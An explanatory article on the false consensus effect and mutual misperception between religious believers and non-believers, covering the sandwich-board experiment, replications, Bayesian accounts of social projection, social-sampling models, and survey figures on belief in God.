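# False consensus and mutual misperception among religious and secular people

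## What false consensus and group misperception mean, and how they are measured

False consensus is the tendency of people who hold a belief or do a certain thing to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. In 1931, Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed that students who admitted to cheating on an exam expected more of their fellow students to have cheated than other students did. Social psychologists have studied the pattern under its present name since 1977. Surveys can check for false consensus among believers (people who believe in God or gods) and non-believers, along with several other errors. People also misjudge what the other side believes, why it believes it, whether it is sincere, and what it thinks of them. Most of the evidence on religion comes from the United States and Europe, some of it from small samples, and the experiment that gave the effect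 its name had little to do with religion.

### The sandwich-board experiment

In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for about half an hour wearing a sandwich board and counting the people who spoke to them. The students believed they had signed up for research on communication techniques. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. Students could refuse and still receive course credit. Each student privately marked whether they agreed or refused, then estimated what percentage of their peers would agree.

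Of the 40 students whom the experimenter asked to advertise Joe's, 28 agreed. On average, those 28 thought that 60.8% of their peers would agree, while the 12 who refused thought that 43.3% would. For the "Repent" sign, 20 students agreed and 20 refused, and their estimates were much further apart, at 63.5% and 23.3%. Textbooks usually quote 62% and 33%, which combine the results for the two signs. With either sign, each group thought most students would choose as it had. Another 104 students only read about the request and imagined their answer. The estimates of those who said they would agree and those who said they would refuse differed by about as much, so the result does not depend on whether the choice was real or imagined.

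The students also rated the personalities of two people, one who had supposedly worn the sign and one who had supposedly refused. Students who had refused drew stronger and more confident conclusions about the wearer than about the refuser. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Ross and colleagues thought this followed from the main effect, because people who see their own choice as the ordinary response to a situation will attribute a different choice to something peculiar about the person who made it.

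### A difference between two groups

The effect is a subtraction. Take the average estimate from the people who hold a view, and subtract the average estimate from the people who reject it, where both groups are estimating the same thing:

false consensus effect = (holders' estimate of the share who hold the view) − (rejecters' estimate of that same share)

For "Eat at Joe's" this gives 60.8 − 43.3 = 17.5 points, and for "Repent" 40.2 points. The formula does not use the true share. Ross and colleagues were explicit that the claim is relative. A man who chooses clerical celibacy knows that few others would, and the hypothesis requires only that he find his choice less odd than other people do. Similarly, 70% of the students agreed to wear the Joe's sign, and those who agreed guessed about 61%, so they contributed to a false consensus effect even though they underestimated the true share.

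Many summaries blur this distinction. The textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines the effect as overestimating how many other people share one's beliefs. That is a different claim, and testing it requires knowing how many people actually share them.

A hypothetical town illustrates the difference between false consensus and group misperception. Suppose that 60% of its adults believe in God, and a researcher asks all of them to guess the percentage. Believers guess 55% on average and non-believers guess 45%. The false consensus effect is the 10-point gap between these guesses. Yet believers underestimate their own share by 5 points. Non-believers underestimate the share of believers by 15 points, which implies that they overestimate their own share by 15 points, at 55% instead of 40%. The average guess across all adults is 51%, which is 9 points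 too low.

The same 10 points could come from quite different towns, all with 60% believers:

| Believers guess | Non-believers guess | False consensus effect | Against the true 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | Both too low |
| 65% | 55% | 10 points | Believers 5 too high, non-believers 5 too low |
| 75% | 65% | 10 points | Both too high |
| 45% | 35% | 10 points | Both too low, and believers wrongly think they are a minority |
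| 55% | 63% | −8 points | Believers 5 too low, non-believers 3 too high |

People who make opposite choices can misjudge their group in the same direction and still show a false consensus effect. Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, asked 52 European American students whether they would vote to write a term paper in groups or individually. About 35% chose groups. These students estimated that 69% of their peers would choose the same, while students who chose to write individually estimated that 55% of their peers would choose groups. Both estimates were far too high, and the 14-point difference between them is the false consensus effect.

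We cannot tell from a false consensus effect in a survey of believers and non-believers which side's estimates are wrong, or even whether anyone has reasoned badly. One's own view is evidence about other people, and it can be rational to use it. Psychologists call this social projection. Krueger and Clement (1994) introduced the term "truly false consensus effect" for the part of the difference between the groups' estimates that remains after allowing for what people can legitimately infer from their own views. In *Perception of Social Distributions*, Nisbett and Kunda (1985) had students estimate how 100 of their fellow students would be distributed across a range of attitudes and habits, then compared the estimates with the actual distribution. They found both false consensus and a good deal of accuracy in the same people.

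### How large the effect is

Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled the early research in a 1985 meta-analysis. Zubrod and colleagues report that it covered 115 tests of the hypothesis from 23 studies. Choi and Cha give 155 tests, but 115 matches the original article's title, and 155 looks like a misprint. The effect size is undisputed, with a correlation of 0.31 between a person's own position and their estimate of how common it is, which is moderate by the standards of social psychology. If the people on each side of an issue were equal in number, the two groups' average estimates would be roughly two thirds of a standard deviation apart.

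*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a collaborative project to repeat well-known psychology experiments, reran two of the short stories that Ross and colleagues had used alongside the sandwich board. In one, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, learns that a crew was filming, and must decide whether to let the chain use the film in a commercial. Among 7,205 participants, those who would sign the release thought that 69% of others would sign, and those who would refuse thought that 43% would sign. In the other story, a driver with an inaccurate speeding ticket can pay the fine or contest it. Among 7,827 participants, those who would pay thought that 72% of others would pay, and those who would contest it thought that 49% would pay. The gaps of 26 and 24 points are larger than the 18 and 20 points that Ross and colleagues had measured with 80 students per story. Several other famous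 findings shrank or vanished in the same project, so the replication is strong evidence that the effect is real.

It is less clear whether the effect is equally strong everywhere. Choi and Cha gave the supermarket story to 49 Korean students and 52 European Americans. Koreans who would sign estimated that 71% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse estimated 32%, a gap of 39 points. The American gap was 9 points. For the term-paper story, the gap was 29 points among Koreans and 14 among Americans. They also gave 13 yes-or-no questions to other students, 53 Koreans and 70 European Americans. The Korean effect was larger on political expectations and personal problems, and smaller on personality traits and views. I would not rely on the exact contrast, though. The American gap of 9 points is half of what Ross and colleagues found with the same story, also among American students,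 which suggests that samples of this size produce quite unstable figures.

The early evidence on religion is thin and mixed. Ross and colleagues gave another 80 students a questionnaire with 34 usable items about their habits, traits and expectations. On 32 items the difference was in the predicted direction, though often very small. One of the two exceptions concerned religion. Students who attended a religious service at least once a month guessed that 26.5% of college students did so, while those who did not guessed 27.5%. By contrast, students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within a decade estimated agreement at 63%, while those who did not estimated it at 35%. One item about attendance among 80 students is weak evidence about belief in God, but it shows that the effect does not always appear. In that questionnaire, the effect was weakest for everyday activities such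 as watching television and playing tennis.

### False uniqueness and the wording of the question

The last row of the table above shows what psychologists call false uniqueness, in which people who hold a view estimate it to be *less* common than people who reject it do. A religious example would be church members who give away a tenth of their income and think the practice is rarer than non-givers think it is. The same subtraction as before then gives a negative number.

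The wording of a question can determine whether the answers show false consensus or false uniqueness. In *False Consensus About False Consensus*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013) asked 104 people recruited online about ten characteristics, including belief in God. Some participants estimated the percentage of people who had a characteristic, some estimated the percentage who lacked it, and some gave both figures, which had to add up to 100. Changing the wording reversed the result for some characteristics, most extremely for having had no money for food in the past year.

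Their explanation is a small model of memory. People think of the acquaintances who fit the category in the question, but they fail to recall all of them. Let α be the fraction that they do recall, somewhere between 0 and 1. Then:

- asked for the share of believers, a person answers α × (believers in their circle);
- asked for the share of non-believers, a person answers α × (non-believers in their circle), which implies that the share of believers is 100 minus that;
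- asked for both, the person has to make the two add up to 100, so the lapses of memory cancel and the answer is the circle's true share.

For example, if someone's circle is 60% believers and α is 0.8, the three wordings give 48%, 68% and 60% for the share of believers. If a researcher asks believers about believers and non-believers about non-believers, and both groups have identical circles, believers answer 48% and non-believers' answers imply 68%. This 20-point false uniqueness effect comes entirely from the wording of the questions.

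Most studies use one of two question wordings, and Galesic and colleagues found that these two give similar results, so the studies can at least be compared with each other. Their own sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect for belief in God, because fewer than twenty believers and fewer than twenty non-believers answered each of the three wordings they tested.

### Errors that need a yardstick

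Researchers can measure the false consensus effect by comparing two groups' answers to the same question, without an outside standard. Measuring other misperceptions between believers and non-believers does require a standard, which depends on the type of error. For guesses about how many believers or non-believers there are, the standard is a good survey of the population in question.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people wrongly think their private view differs from that of most others. For example, most members of a congregation might privately doubt that hell exists while each supposes that the rest are sure of it. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a site where psychology students publish surveys of their campus, describes measuring it by asking each member for their own attitude and their guess at the typical attitude, then comparing the average guess with the average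 attitude. The comparison is valid only if the sample represents the group and people can answer privately, which is harder to arrange in a church hall than on an anonymous form.

Pluralistic ignorance and false consensus can occur together, although they sound like opposites. In the fourth row of the table, believers make up 60% of the town but think they are a 45% minority. Non-believers guess that believers are even fewer, so there is still a false consensus effect of 10 points. Ross and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that both the majority and the minority might misjudge how common something is.

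A person's in-group is the group they belong to, and an out-group is one they do not. Out-group misperception is a measurable gap between what people think members of an out-group are like and what those members report. If non-believers guessed that 80% of churchgoers read Genesis literally, and 50% of churchgoers said that they did, the misperception would be 30 percentage points. Some people think the other side does not really believe what it professes. Self-report cannot settle a dispute about sincerity, so researchers who want to test such a claim need another kind of evidence.

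Meta-perception is what people think another group thinks of them. For example, atheists might expect 70% of Christians to distrust them when 40% of Christians say they do. Researchers can measure this error by comparing one group's estimates with the other group's reported opinions, preferably using the same question for both. If Christians are reluctant to admit distrust, the 40% is too low and the atheists' estimate is more accurate than it appears.

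### Who counts as a believer, and how many there are

The survey figures are an imperfect yardstick, partly because belief and religious affiliation are different things. Non-believers are people who do not believe in God or gods, including atheists and many agnostics. Religiously unaffiliated people, or "nones", are those who answer atheist, agnostic or nothing in particular when asked for their religion, and many of them believe in God.

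Pew Research Center's *Religious and spiritual beliefs*, from its 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study, reports that 83% of US adults believe in God or a universal spirit, and that 54% of all adults believe with absolute certainty. About 16% do not believe, according to Theology and Society's *Most Americans Believe in God, but Many Rarely Attend Church* (2026), which summarises the same study. Gallup found a lower figure for belief, 74% of 1,011 adults, according to Christian Today's *Belief in God, angels, Heaven, Hell and devil hit record lows*. The wording probably explains part of the gap, since Pew's question includes a universal spirit. The method of asking also matters, since Pew found that people are more willing to say they do not believe on a form than to a telephone interviewer.

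Estimates of the religiously unaffiliated share also vary by survey. Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation* puts it at 28% of US adults in the first half of 2026. PRRI (2026), a polling organisation, also found 28% in interviews with 40,000 adults during 2025. Gallup's latest figure, as reported by Christianity Daily, is 24%, a record for that series. Shin's *Believing and Belonging* (2026) puts the share at roughly a third across eight surveys between 2023 and 2026.

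Among religiously unaffiliated Americans, 54% believe in God or a universal spirit. Pew found this belief among 69% of those who call themselves nothing in particular, 43% of agnostics and 7% of atheists. The first group is by far the largest. Baptist Standard's *New Pew study debunks myths about the nonreligious* describes a 2023 Pew survey in which 63% of the unaffiliated were nothing in particular, 20% agnostic and 17% atheist. By these figures, about 15% of American adults are unaffiliated believers, nearly as many as the 16% who do not believe at all. Some religiously affiliated people are also non-believers, since only 72% of American Jews and 74% of Buddhists believe in God or a universal spirit. The wording of the question matters too, as only 13% of the unaffiliated in the 2023 survey believed in the God of the Bible.

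Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Religiously unaffiliated population change* that 1.9 billion people, or 24% of humanity, had no religious affiliation in 2020. Two thirds of them live in China and 5% in the United States. The estimate is based on what people call themselves, so the 24% is not a share of non-believers. In China, for example, 21% of unaffiliated adults burn incense to worship deities at least a few times a year. Pew Research Center (2025) found that spiritual beliefs are widespread among unaffiliated adults in the 22 countries it studied. Their belief in God varies greatly by country. OSV News, reporting on Pew's results, puts it at 92% in Brazil, 77% in South Africa, 18% in Australia and 10% in Sweden.

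The accuracy of a guess about a group's size depends on how the group is defined. Suppose an American says that 20% of the country's adults are "atheists". If the word means people who call themselves atheists, the true figure is about 5%, and the guess is about four times that. If it means everyone who does not believe in God, the figure is 16% and the guess is close. If the speaker meant the religiously unaffiliated, the figure is 28% and the guess is too low.

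## Why people overestimate how many others agree with them

Early researchers thought that if believers and non-believers gave different estimates of how many people believe, somebody had reasoned badly, because a person's own view should not affect the answer. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that people with different views also have different evidence. A believer knows of at least one person who believes, herself, and a non-believer knows of at least one who does not. A sample of one is weak evidence, but it is better than none.

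*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives the example of an engaged couple. The woman enjoys Bergman's films, the man does not, and her estimate of the films' popularity is higher than his. If neither knows the other's taste, both may be reasoning correctly, and the correct gap between their estimates can be calculated.

### A sample of one

Suppose a woman who believes in God moves to a town and knows nothing about the people there. She treats every possible share of believers, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. She then counts herself as the first resident she has met.

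Krueger and Clement work through the same problem with an urn of 100 chips, some blue and some red. There are 101 possible urns, from no blue chips to all blue, and each starts with a probability of 1/101, or 0.0099. Drawing one blue chip rules out the all-red urn and makes the probability of each remaining urn proportional to its share of blue chips. The probability of the urn with 80 blue chips rises from 0.0099 to 0.0158, which is 0.0099 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5. Multiplying each urn's new probability by its share of blue chips and adding the results gives an expected share of 0.67.

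The general formula needs a little calculus. Let n be the number of people someone has observed, including herself, and let k be the number of them who believe. If the true share of believers is p, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Her best estimate is the average of all possible values of p, weighted by that probability:

estimate = ∫ p^(k+1) (1 − p)^(n−k) dp ÷ ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dp

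Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Since ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp = a! b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!, almost everything cancels, which leaves:

estimate = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

A believer who is new to town and knows only about herself has a sample of one person, who believes (n = 1, k = 1), so she should estimate that 2/3 of the town believes. A non-believer in the same position (n = 1, k = 0) should estimate 1/3. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points even though both reason perfectly.

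Few measured gaps are that large. The gap for the "Repent" sign in the sandwich-board experiment was larger, but the gaps for "Eat at Joe's" and both *Many Labs 2* stories were smaller. Dawes reexamined the sandwich-board data and argued that the students had been right to think their own choices were common.

His defence is strongest for people who know nothing else, and those students knew plenty of other students. Suppose that the newcomer talks to 20 residents picked at random, and 8 of them believe. Counting herself, she has now observed 9 believers among 21 people, so she should estimate 10/23, or 43%. A non-believer who talked to the same 20 has observed 8 believers among 21 and should say 9/23, or 39%. Only about 4 points of difference are still reasonable. With m other people in the sample, the justified gap is 1 ÷ (m + 3), whatever those people said:

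| Other people in the sample | Justified gap between believers and non-believers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points |
| 1 | 25 points |
| 4 | 14 points |
| 20 | 4 points |
| 100 | 1 point |
| 1,011 | 0.1 points |

The last row uses the sample size of Gallup's poll on belief in God. Americans who have read that poll and trust it have almost no reason to let their own belief affect their estimate for the country. The table also assumes a uniform prior, and a person who starts with a firmer idea of the figure should adjust their estimate less than the table shows.

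The same arithmetic explains why the effect is much stronger among people who hold minority views, a well-known pattern that Brett Pelham describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). In one sample of college students, the 30% who thought that technologically advanced aliens exist estimated that about 60% of their peers agreed. Their estimate was about 30 points too high, but it was close to the 67% that a person should guess if they know only their own opinion. A member of a 70% majority who also guesses 67% will be off by only 3 points. By this reasoning, non-believers in a mostly religious country will overestimate their own numbers by more than believers do, even if both groups think the same way.

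### Measuring the excess

Krueger and Clement tested whether people generalize from their own views more than is statistically justified. They asked 122 Brown University students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry". The students then estimated what percentage of people would agree with each one. The questionnaire's manual gave the actual percentages for the general population.

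Their measure compares each person's errors with that person's own answers. Suppose that 70% of a town believe in God, 70% in heaven, 30% in reincarnation and 30% in astrology, and that a woman believes in all of these except astrology. She might guess 80% for each of the three things she believes in and 20% for astrology. Her errors are then +10, +10, +50 and −10, and they have a correlation of 0.66 with her own beliefs, which means that she relies on herself too much. If she had guessed 60%, 60%, 60% and 40%, the errors would be −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation would be −0.17, which is slightly too little reliance. In both cases she assumes that most people share her views, which is the best strategy for someone who does not know where she is in the minority. Krueger and Clement call a positive correlation of this kind the truly false consensus effect. (Their own example has the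 same numbers but concerns film actors.)

Among the students, the average correlation between their own answers and their estimates was 0.35, and the correlation between their own answers and their errors was 0.16. Calculations from the published averages show that the statements a student agreed with were roughly 6 points more popular than the ones they rejected, while the students' estimates differed by roughly 14 points. They were right to use their own views as a guide but gave them about twice as much weight as they should have. Without that guide they would have done worse. The correlation between their estimates and the truth was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 after Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers.

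Some of the students read a warning about the bias before they began, some saw the true percentage after every guess, and some got both. None of this measurably reduced the effect.

In a second experiment, 97 students said whether they agreed that "criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Those who agreed estimated that 66% of people would, and those who disagreed estimated 45%. Each student then saw the answer of one other person, supposedly picked at random. They expected that person to be biased too, guessing that someone who agreed would estimate 66% and someone who disagreed 48%. Finally, they could revise their own estimates. Statistically, a student's own answer and the stranger's answer are equally good evidence of how many people agree. Yet the final estimates differed by 21 points depending on the student's own answer, and by fewer than 10 depending on the stranger's.

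Krueger and Clement read this as egocentrism, in which people treat information about themselves as special. Under the formula, though, each answer in a sample of two people should move the estimate by 25 points, which suggests that the students gave their own answer about the right weight and the stranger's far too little.

The third experiment also fits that reading. Another 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. Then they imagined meeting one of the participants by chance, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates about 20 points higher than students who would have refused. After 20 such meetings the gap was still 15 points, when only 4 or 5 were justified. Both groups' estimates, 67% and 52%, were also far too low, since the formula gives more than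 90%. A separate group of 97 students did the same task with coloured chips, and after 20 blue chips in a row they estimated 84%. People are too cautious in drawing conclusions from samples, especially samples of other people.

One weakness is that the 20 strangers were imaginary. Students who doubted that anyone would meet 20 volunteers in a row had some reason to discount them, and nobody lost anything by guessing badly.

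### When the information is real and accuracy pays

The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel removed both weaknesses in an experiment with five sessions of 16 people each, reported in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2000). Everyone made 16 simple choices, such as whether to take their payment immediately or wait a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, they saw what four randomly selected participants had chosen before they estimated the choices of the other eleven, and they earned money for accuracy. They counted their own choice as evidence, but gave it less weight than a stranger's choice. This happened in all five sessions and is the opposite of a truly false consensus effect.

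Engelmann and Strobel (2004) tested how fragile their earlier result was. They put 128 students in Bonn into groups of four and gave each student 10 euros. Each student could choose to hold a lottery, which took 2 euros from everyone in the group and gave a prize of 10 euros to one member at random. The students then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other three groups had chosen a lottery, and an exact answer earned 15 euros.

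Some groups learned how many of their members had chosen a lottery. In other groups, people learned only their own payoff, but they could work out the number from it. A payoff of 8 or 18 euros meant that exactly one member had chosen a lottery, because two lotteries always led to payoffs of 6, 16 or 26 euros.

Among people who saw the number directly, nine groups were mixed, meaning their members had made different choices. In seven of the nine, those who had chosen the lottery gave lower estimates than those who had not, and the average difference across all nine was about 1.5 people out of 12. Among people who had to deduce the number from their payoff, those who had chosen the lottery gave higher estimates in all ten mixed groups, by an average of 3.7 people out of 12. This gap of 31 percentage points is almost exactly what the formula prescribes for someone who knows only their own choice.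 Most people apparently did not notice that they could learn anything from their payoff. They also spent less time on the estimate than people who saw the number, so it is unlikely that they tried to work it out and failed.

In a third condition, people first guessed how many of the other three members of their group had chosen the lottery, and showed an ordinary consensus effect. Once they saw the real number, the effect vanished from their next estimate, so guessing first had not kept them from using the information. But the information did not make them more accurate. Exact guesses were slightly more common among people who saw only their payoff (10 of 48, against 6 of 48), perhaps because the others trusted a sample of four too much.

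Dawes's argument still holds. People should treat their own view as evidence, and they do. Krueger and Clement's finding that people underuse information about others also holds, at least when the information is hypothetical or takes effort to extract. Their stronger claim, that the bias cannot be eliminated, does not hold, because the bias disappeared among students in Bonn once they had the relevant number in front of them and a reason to care.

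A financial incentive to be accurate is not enough to stop people from overestimating how many others are like them. Pelham describes a 1983 study by Brian Mullen of an American television game show whose contestants won prizes for estimating how many members of the studio audience could answer a trivia question. Contestants who knew the answer themselves overestimated the number, even though their errors were costly. But they had no sample of the audience to go on, so their own knowledge was some of the best evidence they had, and the study cannot show that they gave it too much weight.

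When people guess how many others believe in God, their situation is more like the payoff condition in the Bonn experiment than the condition that showed the number on the screen. They can find evidence in polls and in what acquaintances say and do, but they have to think of using it.

### Friends and neighbours as a sample

Even people who make good use of what they know about others can overestimate how many agree with them, because their acquaintances are not a random sample of the country. People mix with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2018), in *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*, list religion among the characteristics on which people's social circles are most alike, together with race and ethnicity, age and socioeconomic status. They note that this similarity arises both because people choose similar friends and because they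 adopt the beliefs of those around them. Both are plausible for religion, since congregations bring believers together every week and many people take their religion from their family.

Their model builds on the simpler one described earlier, in which people think of acquaintances who fit a category but forget some of them. In the new model, people also know that their friends are unusually like them, so they correct for this by leaving out the friends who resemble them most when they estimate a figure for the whole country. In the paper's example, 72% of a red-party voter's circle votes red, compared with 60% of the country. She sets aside the 10% of her circle most similar to herself, all of them red voters, which leaves 69% red among the rest. She then recalls nine tenths of those red voters, so she answers 62%.

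The same calculation works for the hypothetical town in which 60% of adults believe in God. Suppose that everyone sets aside a tenth of their circle and recalls nine tenths of the believers among the rest. The only thing that changes from row to row is how strongly people sort themselves by belief:

| Sorting | Believers in a believer's circle | Believers in a non-believer's circle | Believers estimate | Non-believers estimate | Gap |
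|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| Moderate | 72% | 42% | 62% | 42% | 20 points |
| Strong | 84% | 24% | 74% | 24% | 50 points |

When friendships are not sorted by belief, people overcorrect for having similar friends, and each group gives a lower estimate of its own size than the other group does. Moderate sorting produces a typical false consensus effect. Strong sorting produces a very large one, and in that row of the table non-believers miss the true figure by 36 points and believers by 14. None of these errors involve self-flattery or self-centred reasoning.

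There is good evidence that people know their own social circles. Galesic and colleagues asked a national sample of Dutch adults about ten characteristics, including income, education, health problems and work stress. Averaged across participants, their descriptions of their social circles came close to the true national distributions, with a typical correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for their direct estimates of those distributions. People whose circles were more representative of the country also gave somewhat better national estimates (a correlation of 0.30). When 152 people described their circles twice, a week apart, their answers were fairly stable. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that asking people how their social circle will vote predicts elections better than asking how they will vote themselves.

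None of the ten Dutch characteristics was religious, but the small American survey from 2013 asked about belief in God, worship and the importance of religion. Galesic and colleagues defined a person's circle as the adults that person had met face to face at least twice that year. The gaps between the two groups' estimates for the whole country closely tracked the gaps between their descriptions of their own circles (correlation 0.89). Two things weaken this evidence for religion. The participants were much less religious than the country, with 14% having attended worship in the past week against 47% of Americans in the national comparison survey. And a friend's private doubts are harder to observe than a friend's education, so people may describe their circle's beliefs less accurately than its other features.

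Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024), in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling*, found that people give less weight to online contacts than to offline ones when they judge how common something is. This may limit the effect on their judgments if social media makes their circles more uniform. *Socializing social sampling models* (2023), a study of a friendship network among first-year college students, argues that sampling from friends can explain only part of how people misjudge what is normal.

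### Surroundings that agree

A survey about refugees in Germany gives the clearest evidence linking one-sided surroundings to the truly false consensus effect. Burghartswieser and Rothmund (2021), in *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, questioned 897 German internet users in spring 2016, during a fierce national debate about asylum. Participants answered 16 questions on the topic and estimated what share of Germans were more critical of asylum than they were, and what share were more open. The researchers compared these estimates with each person's actual position in the sample. Someone who is more critical than 90% of the sample but thinks half the country is even more critical scores 40, because they place themselves 40 points too close to the middle.

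Participants also said how often they heard people argue strongly for and against admitting refugees. If they heard mainly their own side at least once a week, they counted as living in an agreeing environment:

| Environment | Share of participants | Average truly false consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly agreeing | 28% | 39.9 points |
| Both sides often | 44% | 22.7 points |
| Neither side often | 16% | 21.6 points |
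| Mostly disagreeing | 13% | 12.7 points |

The agreeing group scored 0.73 standard deviations above people who often heard both sides, 0.79 above people who rarely heard either, and 1.25 above people who mostly heard the opposition. Psychologists usually call a difference above 0.8 large.

These scores are not comparable with the gaps between two groups given earlier, and Burghartswieser and Rothmund's method inflates the totals. A person at the edge of the range of opinion can err only towards the middle, by up to 100 points, while a person in the centre can err by up to 50 points in either direction. The researchers acknowledge this, and the differences between environments remained when they controlled for each person's distance from the centre.

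It is harder to establish that agreeing surroundings cause people to overestimate support for their views. People who already think that most of the country agrees with them may remember hearing more agreement, and closed-minded people may both avoid opponents and overestimate support. Either would produce the same results without any influence from the surroundings. Talking about immigration face to face was associated with being in an agreeing environment rather than hearing little from either side, but using the internet more for news about it was not associated with being in an agreeing environment. Conservatives were also more likely to be in one (46% of people on the right and 19% of those on the left), partly because they felt more threatened by immigration. It is reasonable to guess that religious communities work in the same way, but this survey cannot confirm it.

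### Wanting others to agree

People may also overestimate agreement because they want to be accepted. Pelham cites work by Mauricio Carvallo and colleagues, who found that the need to belong, the desire for acceptance by and connection with others, pushes people towards false consensus. People expect to be accepted by those who share their opinions, so they see more shared opinions than there are. This idea applies to religion, where agreement often comes with membership of a community.

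Krueger and Clement tested a related explanation, that people attribute attractive qualities to themselves and everyone else. Students in their study rated how socially desirable it was to agree with each of the 40 statements. They preferred to endorse desirable statements and expected others to do the same, but the false consensus effect was unchanged after controlling for this.

A study of a political crisis in Israel is relevant to how people with strong convictions estimate agreement with their views. In January 2023, the government proposed reducing the Supreme Court's powers, and mass protests followed. Simunovic, Dorfman and Katzir (2024), in *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform*, surveyed 498 Jewish Israelis and in May asked them to estimate how the population was divided. Supporters of the reform thought that 51% of Israelis supported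 it and 32% opposed it. Opponents thought that 54% opposed it and 31% supported it. Each camp believed it was the majority, and their estimates of support for the reform were 20 points apart.

The effect was strongest among people with the most extreme views, weaker among those one step less extreme, and not significant among people with moderate or neutral opinions. Simunovic and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them. They say each camp wants to believe most people are on its side.

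The pattern can be explained without a motive. The researchers sorted people into two camps by their views on the reform and their general political orientation, so a "supporter" with a neutral view had almost no opinion on the reform to project onto others. People with mild opinions on opposite sides have only slightly different evidence. People with extreme views probably also have more one-sided friends, as the German survey would suggest. The study did not vary anyone's motives, so it cannot separate these possibilities. It also cannot show which camp was closer to the truth, because the sample left out ultra-Orthodox Jews and Palestinian citizens of Israel.

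A universal need for agreement should lead everyone to overestimate how many others agree with them, but in at least one American study some people underestimated it. Rabinowitz, Latella and colleagues (2016), in *Beliefs about Childhood Vaccination in the United States*, asked 367 people recruited online how many liberals and conservatives would agree with 20 statements about vaccines. Conservatives overestimated how many like-minded people agreed with them, and liberals underestimated it. The sample was not representative, and participants could only answer in steps of 25 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

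### Different readings of the same question

People on opposite sides may also have different things in mind when they answer. In one experiment in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, participants answered either a general or a specific version of a question. The general version left more room for interpretation and produced larger false consensus effects. In further experiments, people who made different choices tended to interpret the options in ways that fitted those choices.

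People can interpret a survey question about belief in God in different ways. Many religiously unaffiliated Americans believe in some God or universal spirit but not in the God of the Bible. If a believer counts belief in any higher power and an atheist counts only belief in the God of the Bible, they will give very different estimates of how many people believe in God, even if they agree completely about what their neighbours think. Defining God in the survey should therefore narrow the gap between believers' and non-believers' estimates.

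Galesic and colleagues' 2013 paper lists five explanations for false consensus. One is that people think their circumstances led them to their view and would lead others to it too. By this explanation, a man who believes in God because the order of nature seems to him to require a creator would expect anyone who looks at nature to believe as well.

### Telling the causes apart

Some of these causes can operate without the others. Few people have friends who have been asked to wear a sandwich board saying "Repent", so a biased sample of friends cannot directly explain why students who agreed and students who refused gave such different estimates. Their own choice must have mattered. In the Bonn lottery, participants had no obvious reason to want strangers to share their taste in lotteries and could earn 15 euros by being right, yet the gap in the payoff condition was 31 points. A large effect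 therefore does not require a wish for agreement. Such a wish might still add to the effect for religious belief, where people care far more about the answer, but testing this would take an experiment that changes how much people want agreement while keeping their information the same.

It is hard to separate the influence of people's own beliefs from that of their friends. Believers tend to have believing friends, so in most surveys the two rise and fall together, and either could explain the correlation of 0.89 between people's social circles and their estimates. People whose beliefs differ from those of most of their friends, such as believers with mostly secular friends, can help distinguish them. If friends were the whole explanation, these people would overestimate the other side. The Germans who mostly heard from their opponents come closest to this situation. They still placed themselves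 12.7 points nearer to the middle of public opinion than they were, though some of that gap may be an artefact of how the score was calculated.

People's estimates of how common a belief is may also influence whether they hold it. Krueger and Clement point out that nearly all the evidence is correlational, and that people do conform to what they think is normal. Someone who thinks that everyone in town believes in God may go along with it. In their sandwich-board experiment, 43% of students who first heard about the unanimous strangers said they would wear the sign, against 31% of those who decided beforehand. Krueger and Clement treat the difference as chance, but it only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. They also cite a study of kidney patients, in which those whose transplants had succeeded gave higher estimates of the general success rate than those whose transplants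 had failed or who were still waiting. The patients' estimates could not have caused their results, so the influence must have run mainly from experience to estimate. But people can take up or drop a religious belief in response to what they think their neighbours believe.

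## How people estimate the number of believers and non-believers

The obvious way to measure false consensus about religion is to ask a national sample whether they believe in God and what percentage of adults they think do, then compare believers' and non-believers' estimates with each other and with a good survey that used the same wording. This measurement appears to be missing. Galesic and colleagues asked about belief in God in a small 2013 survey, but had too few participants to give a usable figure. Larger studies cover religious affiliation, churchgoing or the make-up of political parties instead.

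The closest substitute for an estimate of the number of believers is an estimate of churchgoing. Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, asked 616 adults recruited online to estimate 25 figures about Britain, including the percentage of adults who go to church every week. The average answer was 21%. The researchers compared it with a figure of 1.3% from the Church Times, an Anglican newspaper. That figure may cover only the Church of England, but even a generous count of all weekly churchgoers would be far below 21%.

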